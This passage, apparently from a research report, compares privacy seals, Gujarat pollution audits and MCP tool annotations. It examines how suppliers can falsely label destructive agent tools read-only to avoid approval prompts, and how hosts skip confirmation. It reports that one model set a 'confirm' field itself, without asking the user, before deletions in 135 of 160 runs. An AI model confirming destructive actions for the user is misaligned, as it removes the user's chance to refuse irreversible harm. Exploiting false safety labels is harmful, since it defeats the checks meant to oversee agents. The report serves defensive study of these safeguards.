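| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with seals may do worse because they tend to be complicated, and a complicated site can fail an automated test in more ways than a simple page. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with email forms or downloads, and allowed for popularity and type of site. TRUSTe's sites still did worse, though his estimates imply they were roughly one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy, rather than twice as likely.

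The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is weaker than the table suggests. With only three bad sites, its advantage could be due to chance. Edelman's estimate for the complicated sites went against BBBOnLine, though that could also be chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. This was slow, and it had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It later closed the program to new applicants.

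Edelman also looked up old lists of TRUSTe's members. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. He had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% in the table because it covers all members, not just those among the most popular sites.

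### Why dubious sites want a seal

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew only that a site had the seal should have trusted it slightly less than one without it.

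Edelman explains this by *adverse selection*, in which an offer open to everyone attracts mostly the people the other side least wants. Healthy people, for example, are more likely to buy annuities, which pay out until the buyer dies. A site that visitors already trust gains little from a seal, but one that makes its money by collecting email addresses may gain a lot, because some hesitant visitors will sign up when they see it. If the certifier seldom refuses anyone, the seal costs both sites about the same, so the dubious site has more reason to buy it.

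Edelman suggests that companies may keep paying for such a seal because some visitors are slow to learn to ignore it and others never do. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal.

The certifier could prevent this by rejecting bad sites, but it earned a fee only for sites it accepted. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe did expel a few members. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008), a consultancy's review of privacy seals, reports three terminations in the 2007 financial year, the only such figure any seal scheme had published.

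Tool annotations should suffer less from adverse selection than TRUSTe's seals did. Annotations are free, and correctly labeling a harmless tool as safe spares its users needless prompts, so honest suppliers have a better reason to label their tools than honest websites had to buy a seal. Still, a dishonest supplier can add a false label as easily as an honest supplier can add a true one.

### TRUSTe's reply to Edelman

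TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study on the day Edelman publicized it. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes before they were certified. It considered SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It argued that TRUSTe erred towards rating companies as trustworthy, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating them as untrustworthy.

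The objection to the measure has some force, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman's example was Maxmoolah, which promised free gifts to people who completed its partners' offers. A test address entered there received 485 emails a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so the seal may have been correct under TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied in effect that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, and he measured what they care about. His study therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to safe websites, not that members broke their privacy promises. Similarly, a "non-destructive" label on a tool that sends emails can be correct and still mislead users who take it to mean the tool is safe.

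TRUSTe also responded about four companies that Edelman had named. It said two, including Maxmoolah, had left the program. A third, Webhancer, was still certified and would have to submit its tracking software to a new program for downloads. TRUSTe had listed the fourth, FunWebProducts, by mistake and had never certified it. According to Galexia, TRUSTe claimed more than a dozen such mistakes in its member list, many of which had gone uncorrected for over a year. If a dozen of Edelman's 50 untrustworthy sites had never held a seal, about 4% of genuine holders would still be untrustworthy. Visitors also have little reason to rely on a seal if the certifier can't say who holds it.

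### Faulty P3P policies and missed reviews

A 2010 survey of compact P3P policies by Leon and colleagues gave more direct evidence about TRUSTe's own checks. It included all 3,417 sites on TRUSTe's membership list. Only 391 of them sent a compact policy, and 134 of those (34.3%) had errors. The rate for all the sites in the survey was 33.7%, so the seal made no visible difference. TRUSTe's sites might have compared worse without a few hosting companies that raised the overall rate.

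In MediaPost's *Web Sites With Truste Seal Of Approval Get Second Look*, TRUSTe's president said the company concentrated on written policies, which consumers could read, and on whether sites let people opt out of third-party tracking. She said it did not check compact policies, but promised to question the companies involved. TRUSTe could reasonably check some things and not others, but Internet Explorer acted on the compact policy, and visitors could not tell from the seal that nobody had checked that policy.

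In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had told the public that it recertified every member annually but had skipped the review in more than 1,000 instances from 2006 until January 2013. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc.*, these reviews were supposed to catch changes since the last one, such as a new use of personal data or a switch to advertising. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit, in some cases until 2013.

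TRUSTe (2014) replied that the missed reviews all involved clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of those it was due to conduct, and that it had since fixed the process. Its chief executive expressed regret that the company had not met its own standards but called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The complaint doesn't allege that the unreviewed sites had done anything wrong, but TRUSTe could not have known whether they had, since nobody had reviewed them.

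TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review and a small sum compared with the fees it charged. The FTC's order, made final the following March, prohibits the company from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015). The Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group, asked the FTC for stronger sanctions on behalf of several consumer and child-health organizations.

### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

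TRUSTe's record fits the theory that paying customers make a checker lenient, but can't prove it, because the company may just have been careless. An experiment in Gujarat provides much better evidence. Researchers changed the auditors' incentives at some factories, kept them the same at others, and then measured the pollution themselves.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

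In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a formal review.

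The experiment covered all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
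- **Payment:** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- **Rechecks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places in the factory and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

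Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the factories that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, while the rechecks found 59% over it. The auditors apparently chose figures that showed compliance without looking too good. They even gave ordinary readings to some very clean factories, perhaps because inventing a reading cost less than taking one.

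In the rechecks, 56% of readings across all pollutants were within the limits, while auditors had reported about 85%. Duflo and colleagues treat the 29-percentage-point gap as false reports of compliance. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a single mismatch would prove little, but random changes would produce errors in both directions.

Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have reduced their pollution for the day, and honest auditors would then have reported low readings. This can't explain much of the gap, because factories under the new rules also knew the dates and the gap there was only about 5 points. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

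The new rules did not end false reporting. Under them, 39% of particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks. Some auditors may have kept their old habits, or found that they could still take shortcuts because only one reading in five was rechecked.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm reported more violations at factories where the researchers had assigned and paid it than at factories that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

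### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings varied). Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution.

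The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories cleaned up, while those slightly over the limit mostly didn't. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator warned factories of closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed factories' behavior only where a bad report was likely to lead to a penalty.

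### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The bonus for accuracy may have mattered, since reported pollution rose sharply under the new rules at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and did not rise under the old rules. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all the assigned auditors at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old rules reported more accurately after one of their factories was rechecked.

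Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if someone sometimes rechecked its work. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures, or pass some of the money back to the factory. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring anything. This is plausible, but it is an argument from incentives, not a result of the experiment.

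Energy Star suggests that a check can be reliable even when the inspected company pays for it. Few labelled products now fail its tests, but EPA and the accreditation bodies oversee the testers. In Gujarat, the rules allowed for punishing bad auditors, but hardly anyone looked for them. Who pays therefore seems to matter most when nobody oversees the inspectors.

### From factories to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, although they believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits. It could easily arise in software, where developers already choose and pay the laboratories that review apps for Google's security badge. If a directory of agent tools verified annotations this way, reviewers would have the same reason to be lenient, and a supplier in a hurry would look for the least demanding reviewer.

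Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy. Factories there could not avoid the audit without risking closure, whereas a tool supplier who dislikes a directory's reviewers can publish the tool elsewhere. The regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, but a supplier may not much mind if a directory removes its tool or a host goes back to asking the user before each call. The central fund also needs money. The researchers raised it in Gujarat, and many tools are free, so their suppliers have no income from which to collect a fee.

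False labels would also be harder to detect from statistics alone. In Gujarat, auditors' false reports were detectable because too many readings fell just under the pollution limit. A true-or-false annotation has no such threshold, so a registry full of false read-only labels could look the same as one full of harmless tools until someone ran the tools.

Rechecking, however, should be easier for AI tools than it was for factories. A college that measured a chimney ten days after the auditor could never be sure that the factory had been running in the same way. Two reviewers with copies of a tool can run the same version with the same inputs on the same test files, which makes any disagreement between them much harder to blame on circumstances. Much of this advantage is lost when a tool runs on the supplier's own servers, because the supplier can change the code between the two tests.

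## How complete and accurate published tool annotations are

Researchers who surveyed published agent tools in summer 2026 found that between 41% and 74% carried at least one annotation, depending on which servers they reached. There is much less evidence on whether the annotations are accurate. In one large study, researchers compared tools' written descriptions with their code and found mismatches in 11% of tools, but they did not examine annotations. In a smaller study, researchers compared annotations with another set of labels but couldn't establish which set was right, partly because careful people disagree about which tools are destructive.

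### A census of 98,291 tools

Suppliers can list their servers in a public directory, the official MCP registry. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, copied the whole registry on 27 July 2026 and found 18,688 servers. They excluded about half, which offered no remote connection, because testing those would have meant running the suppliers' code. They asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools, but only 4,838 returned any, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. They recorded the annotations on the resulting 98,291 tools but did not call any of the tools, so the census measures how complete the annotations are, not how accurate they are.

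Publishers put at least one annotation on 74.0% of the tools. But one publisher, Pipeworx, supplied 1,274 of the servers and 45% of the tools, and it filled in all four annotations on every tool. The other publishers put at least one annotation on 52.8% of their tools.

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
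| Read-only, with `destructiveHint` also filled in | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Not read-only, declared non-destructive | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| Not read-only, declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Suppliers declared at least 62.6% of all tools read-only or non-destructive, about 20 times the share they declared destructive. Excluding Pipeworx, the ratio falls to about 11 to one.

This doesn't show that suppliers are hiding dangerous tools, because many tools only look things up, and the supplier of a destructive tool can leave the field empty, since the protocol treats a tool as destructive by default. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) listed every tool they could find in 40 server repositories and judged 319 of 1,519 (21%) destructive, counting tools that send messages, move money or run commands. That is far more than 3%, but unlabelled tools could account for most of the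 difference.

Pipeworx's labelling also has a large effect on the census totals. The most common set of values (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of tools from other publishers, so roughly 80% of Pipeworx's tools must have had it. These labels may well be right, since a publisher could offer thousands of lookup tools. But if Pipeworx applies them from a template, one mistake in the template could produce thousands of false labels, much as a single web host accounted for 23% of the faulty P3P policies.

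Suppliers who annotate their tools seem to distinguish between them. Among servers with several tools and at least one annotation, 76.7% used more than one set of annotation values, although a server's most common set typically covered about four-fifths of its tools.

### A random draw of servers that run locally

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that run on the user's own machine, most of which the census had left out. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 that suppliers distribute through npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages, and tried once to start each server, without repairing it or supplying credentials. Only 195 started, while 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable.

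The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Of the 194 servers with any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Suppliers apparently make a single decision about whether to annotate a whole server, perhaps when they choose a template or read the documentation.

This pattern makes the 58.8% figure less precise than a sample of 2,766 tools would suggest. One server had 300 tools, so its supplier's decision whether to annotate them could alone move the figure by about 11 percentage points. Among servers, 63% annotated none of their tools, though sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 56% to 70%.

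Afsar had earlier run the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of reference examples and popular community projects. Sixteen of them started, and 41.5% of the tools on those 16 had no annotations. Afsar concludes that hand-picked samples make coverage look better because they include many reference servers, whose developers do annotate. That is plausible, but if the developers in this sample also annotated either all their tools or none, one or two large servers could account for the whole difference.

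### Why the samples disagree

In a third count, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected tools from 100 servers that ranked highly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools had annotations, the lowest share of any sample. Because these servers ranked highly, this result makes it harder to explain the differences between samples by popularity.

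| Sample | Tools | With any annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without Pipeworx | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Hand-picked servers (Afsar) | 200 | 58.5% |
| Random local servers from npm (Afsar) | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Popular servers on GitHub (Shi, Fu and colleagues) | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Timing may explain part of the gap. Shi, Fu and colleagues searched for security flaws in February 2026 and probably collected their tools around the same time, months before the other surveys. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in the registry in mid-July and 24,135 in late August, and the number available only remotely grew by 70% in those 39 days. A coverage figure could therefore become outdated within a few months.

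Remote servers may also differ from local ones because a company that hosts a server for customers is more likely to want a place in Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory, and both require annotations. Another possible reason is that some software kits, including the official Go kit, fill in annotations automatically, while Afsar's sample contained only servers distributed as JavaScript packages.

About half the servers in both registry studies never responded. A server that doesn't start can't harm users, but servers that need credentials may well be in use, and no one knows how their suppliers label tools. The studies also count every server equally, however many people use it, so they can't show how often an agent encounters an unlabelled tool in practice.

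### Comparing descriptions with code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) compares tools' code with their descriptions, the short texts that models read when choosing a tool. Suppliers also write these descriptions, and MCP has no mechanism for checking them.

The researchers defined a tool as inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

Here Φ stands for what the tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changing stored data, sending data elsewhere or using a lot of computing power. "Claim" marks what the description conveys, and "act" marks what the code does. A tool therefore fails if its description overstates, understates or misidentifies its function, or is too vague to judge. It also fails if the code has an effect the description omits. A description that lists a side effect the code doesn't have still passes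 this second test, which suits a study of safety.

The detector, DCIChecker, finds each tool in a server's source code and gathers the code behind it, following calls to other parts of the same project up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations such as network requests. It then gives the tool's description and code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two separate prompts, one to check whether the description is consistent with the code and one to check whether it is inconsistent. If the two answers agree, including on the kind of problem, the detector accepts them. If they differ, it uses a third prompt to have the model weigh the reasons given for each answer and decide.

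The detector's accuracy depends heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers tested it on 400 real tools that they had labelled by hand. With only the first question, the model found 47% of the inconsistent tools. With only the second, it found all of them, but 21% of the tools it flagged were consistent. The combined method found 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (recall), and 96.00% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent (precision). It needed the third prompt for 38% of the tools.

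The recall figure is too high for the study as a whole. Half of the 400 test tools were ones the detector had flagged, but it flagged only 11% of the tools it checked. Of the 200 test tools it had not flagged, five (2.5%) were inconsistent. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools among all 15,123 it did not flag. On that estimate, the detector found around 83% of the inconsistent tools, and about 13% of all tools were inconsistent. Five misses are too few for a precise correction, but the published count of inconsistent tools is probably somewhat low.

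### More exaggeration than hidden harm

Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran the detector on 2,214 servers written in Python. It flagged inconsistencies in 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had both a description and code to compare, or 11.2%. The paper's headline figure of 9.93% also includes 2,170 tools without a description. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. An agent connected to three of these servers at random would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one such tool.

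The problems were concentrated, with 183 servers accounting for 60% of the inconsistent tools. The same kind of mistake also tended to recur within a server, perhaps because suppliers copied their own templates.

The most common problem, accounting for 35.4% of cases, was descriptions of things the code could not do. The researchers suspect that many suppliers had described features they planned but never built. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8% of cases, or about 2.8% of all the tools checked.

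That 2.8% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers counted each tool only under its main problem. They found a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange whose description said the user would have to approve each order, but whose code submitted orders directly. The description is an exaggeration, since the safeguard doesn't exist, but a user would care more about the unapproved trade. Another tool was described as running database queries "safely" but ran any command it received and saved the changes.

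Other cases were clearer examples of hidden effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another, described as only repeating a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. Some errors posed little danger, such as a weather description attached to a tool that looked up exchange rates.

The study compared each tool's code with its name, input format and written description, and ignored `readOnlyHint` and the other risk labels. A tool named `delete_file`, described accurately as deleting a file but labelled read-only, would have passed. The tool that revealed a secret key failed, though a read-only label on it could be correct because the tool changes nothing. The 2.8% therefore doesn't measure how often tools are falsely labelled safe. It does show that suppliers leave out important effects even in written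 descriptions, where they have room to explain them.

### The nearest thing to an audit of annotations

Nobody seems to have run a large random sample of annotated tools and compared each annotation with what the tool did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, come closest. They compiled a list of 536 tools from 20 servers and put each tool into one of five classes according to how easily someone could undo its effects:

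- no effect
- restorable, if the earlier state can be put back exactly
- compensable, if a further action reaches an acceptable result at a known cost
- hard to recover
- irreversible

Under their policy, a host asks the user before running a tool in any of the last three classes.

The researchers then translated suppliers' annotations into the same classes. A read-only tool became "no effect", and any other open-world tool became "irreversible". The remaining tools became "restorable" if the annotations marked them as non-destructive and "hard to recover" if not. The researchers could make the comparison for 481 tools.

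The two classifications differed for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The annotations indicated a higher risk than the list for 85 tools and a lower risk for 33. The list required approval for 150 of the compared tools, and a host relying on the annotations would have skipped the approval prompt for 20 of them, or 13%. Suppliers had labelled ten of those 20 read-only, but the list classified them as irreversible.

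Waghmare and Sufi say these figures are not error rates, because their list is only a draft. They wrote it with help from an AI system, and when Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the list for only 75 of 148 tools. He gave 67 tools a higher risk rating than they had on the list and six a lower one. If his stricter ratings are right, more than 20 annotations may understate the risk. There were also mistakes in the review process. For example, the AI system suggested that a browser tool called `browser_find` had no effect, because it missed an option that lets the tool write its output to a file.

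Unlike app privacy labels, the annotations overstated risk more often than they understated it. This may be partly because the researchers filled in fields that suppliers had left empty with the protocol's cautious default, and put every open-world tool that wasn't read-only in the highest class. The 20 servers were also not a random sample. They included official examples and products from established companies, whose labels may be better than average.

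### Renaming, overwriting and sending

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "destructive". The Model Context Protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, while most researchers ask whether someone can undo the change. The same change is often destructive under one test but not the other.

Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, classifies each tool as reversible or irreversible. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts individual calls into risk tiers by how reversible they are and how much they could affect.

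| Action | Under MCP's wording | Under other definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Appending to a file | Non-destructive, since it only adds | Irreversible in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* |
| Renaming something | Destructive if read strictly, since the new name replaces the old one | Reversible in *Do I Need the Cloud?* for a file in the user's own workspace |
| Overwriting a file | Destructive | Destructive for Yao and colleagues if irreversible; restorable for Waghmare and Sufi if a saved copy meets their conditions |
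| Sending an email | Arguably non-destructive, since it adds a message | Destructive for Yao and colleagues; irreversible for Waghmare and Sufi if it goes to outsiders |

Yao and colleagues had language models label tools and then asked two people to label 60 of them independently. The people were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had called a tool destructive, but the people thought its action was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Excluding such actions would reduce the number of tools counted as destructive by about 12%.

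A backup alone doesn't always make overwriting a file reversible. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

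The right label can also depend on the user's software. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and all three lost text from a formatted editor that had not saved it. The supplier of a tool that closes browser tabs can't know which of these cases applies to a user, so no single label is right for everyone.

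Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders, such as sending an email, as irreversible, because deleting a sent message doesn't make the recipient forget it. They admit that their rule is less clear when a notification is only incidental to another change, and this was one source of disagreement in their review.

Tools that can do several things, like `execute_sql`, are also hard to label accurately. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, the same tool can fall into different tiers depending on its inputs, such as when one call reads a few records and another exports them in bulk. Because one annotation covers all calls, a cautious supplier has to label the tool for its worst use, and the user sees a warning even when the agent is doing something harmless.

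### Agreeing on the action but not on its severity

People seem to agree more readily on what a tool does than on how dangerous it is. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labeled 120 tools by type of action, such as reading, deleting, sending or spending. Their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools.

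Agreement scores on similar scales were lower for judgements that involve severity or authority. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), an independent rater checked whether each of 150 tools needed permission to read, write or administer. The rater agreed with the researchers on 82% of the tools, for a score of 0.70. Most disagreements were over whether a tool wrote data or administered a system. Yao and colleagues' two main language models also scored 0.70 on whether a tool was destructive.

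The comparison is rough because these scores come from different tools and questions. Yan's labellers also saw only the tool names, descriptions and input formats that suppliers provided, so their agreement shows that they read the text the same way but doesn't show that it was true. Still, a label such as "sends messages" would leave suppliers less room for honest disagreement than "destructive" does, and a host could decide for itself which actions need approval.

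The dispute affects any count of tools wrongly labeled safe, including Yao and colleagues' figures, which suggest that at least 5% of destructive tools are mislabeled this way. Such a count could include both a renaming tool marked non-destructive and a deletion tool marked read-only, although only the deletion tool's supplier has clearly misled anyone. If suppliers tend to label the disputed actions safe, honest disagreement could account for a good part of the total.

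Read-only labels are less open to dispute, but some cases are still borderline. Shi, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves the user's city in a local history and updates a profile. The tool changes stored data, though its supplier might think of it as a lookup.

Directories that review annotations have to settle these questions for suppliers. OpenAI's developer documentation groups creating, updating, deleting, posting and sending as "write or destructive" actions, which is much broader than MCP's definition of destructive. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that "one or more" annotations did not appear to match the tool's behaviour. The developer was asked to justify each value, but the quoted passage doesn't identify which annotation the reviewer thought was wrong.

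## What host applications and models do with annotations

Most host applications ignore tool annotations. Yao and colleagues read the code of 41 open-source hosts and found that labelling a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of them. By default, 32 of the 41 let an agent call a destructive tool without asking anyone. If hosts instead asked for approval before calling any tool not labelled safe, most destructive calls would need approval, and nearly all the exceptions would come from tools falsely labelled safe. Users would also see many more prompts, and the evidence suggests they would approve most without much thought.

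### Two chances to ask the user

A user can get the chance to refuse a tool call in two ways. The host can show an approval prompt before it forwards the call, or the server can use a feature called *elicitation* to send a question that the host shows to the user. Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and the MCP specification has no rule for whether a server should go ahead or refuse when the host doesn't.

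Servers and hosts can therefore each leave it to the other to ask the user for confirmation. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user to confirm, but goes ahead if the host doesn't support elicitation. By default, the coding assistant Cline and at least three other hosts neither pass on such questions nor show prompts of their own, so their users could lose a database without being asked to confirm. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's confirmations by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

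### Destructive tools that run without confirmation

To find out how often servers ask, the researchers took the 200 repositories with the most GitHub stars from the 17,554 listed in the official MCP registry, plus 800 chosen at random from the rest. They read the code without running it. A program flagged tools that looked destructive, for example because their names contained "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies then examined 366 of the flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive, using a broad definition that includes sending messages and running arbitrary commands.

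The models also recorded what each server did by default before running the tool.

| Server's safeguard | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| None, and no destructive label | 70% |
| A destructive label only | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

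Servers therefore have no confirmation step for about 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, because the flagging program missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that the models searched in full, and the researchers had to estimate the missing tools from that small sample.

The two people who checked 60 of the tools agreed with the models about the safeguard on 58. To test the models against known answers, the researchers also rewrote the confirmation code or labels of 20 tools, and both models got all 20 right.

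The third row covers tools with a field such as `confirm`, which the agent has to set to true. The model can fill in the field itself, so the field doesn't ensure that the user has approved the action. In tests where the user had asked for a deletion, one model set the field to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without checking with the user.

Elicitation is rare, and most destructive tools that use it can run without the user's answer. Of the 1,000 repositories, 19 contain destructive tools that ask the user for confirmation by default, 168 tools in total. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept a confirmation from the model instead, 30 run without confirmation, and 38 refuse to run.

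### What hosts do by default

The 41 hosts are 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to build their own agents. Yao and colleagues mostly chose popular projects. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code handled an ordinary tool call. A second agent, from another company, traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

| Default for an ordinary tool call | Applications | SDKs |
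|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the tool's annotations | 1 | 0 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The researchers also ran seven of the hosts with a test server whose tool deleted a note. Five deleted the note without prompting the user for approval, even though the tool was labeled destructive. The other two showed a dialog or refused the call because no user was present to approve it.

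SDK makers expect application developers to add their own approval step, which partly explains the SDK figures. Seven of the 16 SDKs have an approval option that is off by default, five offer a more general way to intercept calls, and four have neither. Many developers apparently don't add an approval step. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) that found an approval step in only 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub.

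Well-known commercial products seem to do better. The researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, and relied on documentation because they couldn't read the code. The overall results then changed in a way that implies these seven almost never run a destructive tool without some kind of check.

### Codex CLI, VS Code and the advantage of a safe label

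Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is the only host in the table that bases decisions on annotations. It asks the user about a tool unless the supplier has labelled it non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. It also asks about unlabelled tools, in line with MCP's cautious default.

VS Code also responds to annotations, but only to claims of safety. It asks the user before ordinary tool calls but skips the prompt for tools labelled read-only (and for servers running in a sandbox). Yao and colleagues count it among the 39 hosts where a destructive label changes nothing, because it prompts for tools not labelled read-only whether or not the supplier labels them destructive. In both hosts, a supplier can avoid prompts by claiming a tool is safe, much as websites got cookies past Internet Explorer with a favourable privacy policy.

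According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only. This protects against careless labelling, but a dishonest supplier would just leave out the destructive label.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI adds powerful but dangerous support for MCP in ChatGPT dev mode* reports that ChatGPT's developer mode also uses the labels, treating tools labelled read-only as read-only and asking for confirmation before running any others. OpenAI tells suppliers that annotations help in choosing when to ask for confirmation, but warns that they don't replace checks in the server.

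In July 2026, Codex CLI added an approval mode called "writes", which lets tools labelled read-only run without a prompt and asks for approval before running others. In *The Writes Mode*, a developer's article about the feature, Vaughan (2026) argues that this encourages suppliers to label their tools, because their users then get fewer prompts. A supplier who falsely labels a harmful tool read-only gets the same benefit.

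Users rarely see the labels. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, annotations are most commonly used to decide when to ask for confirmation, but no host displayed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature to a filter was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

### Pairing each tool with each host

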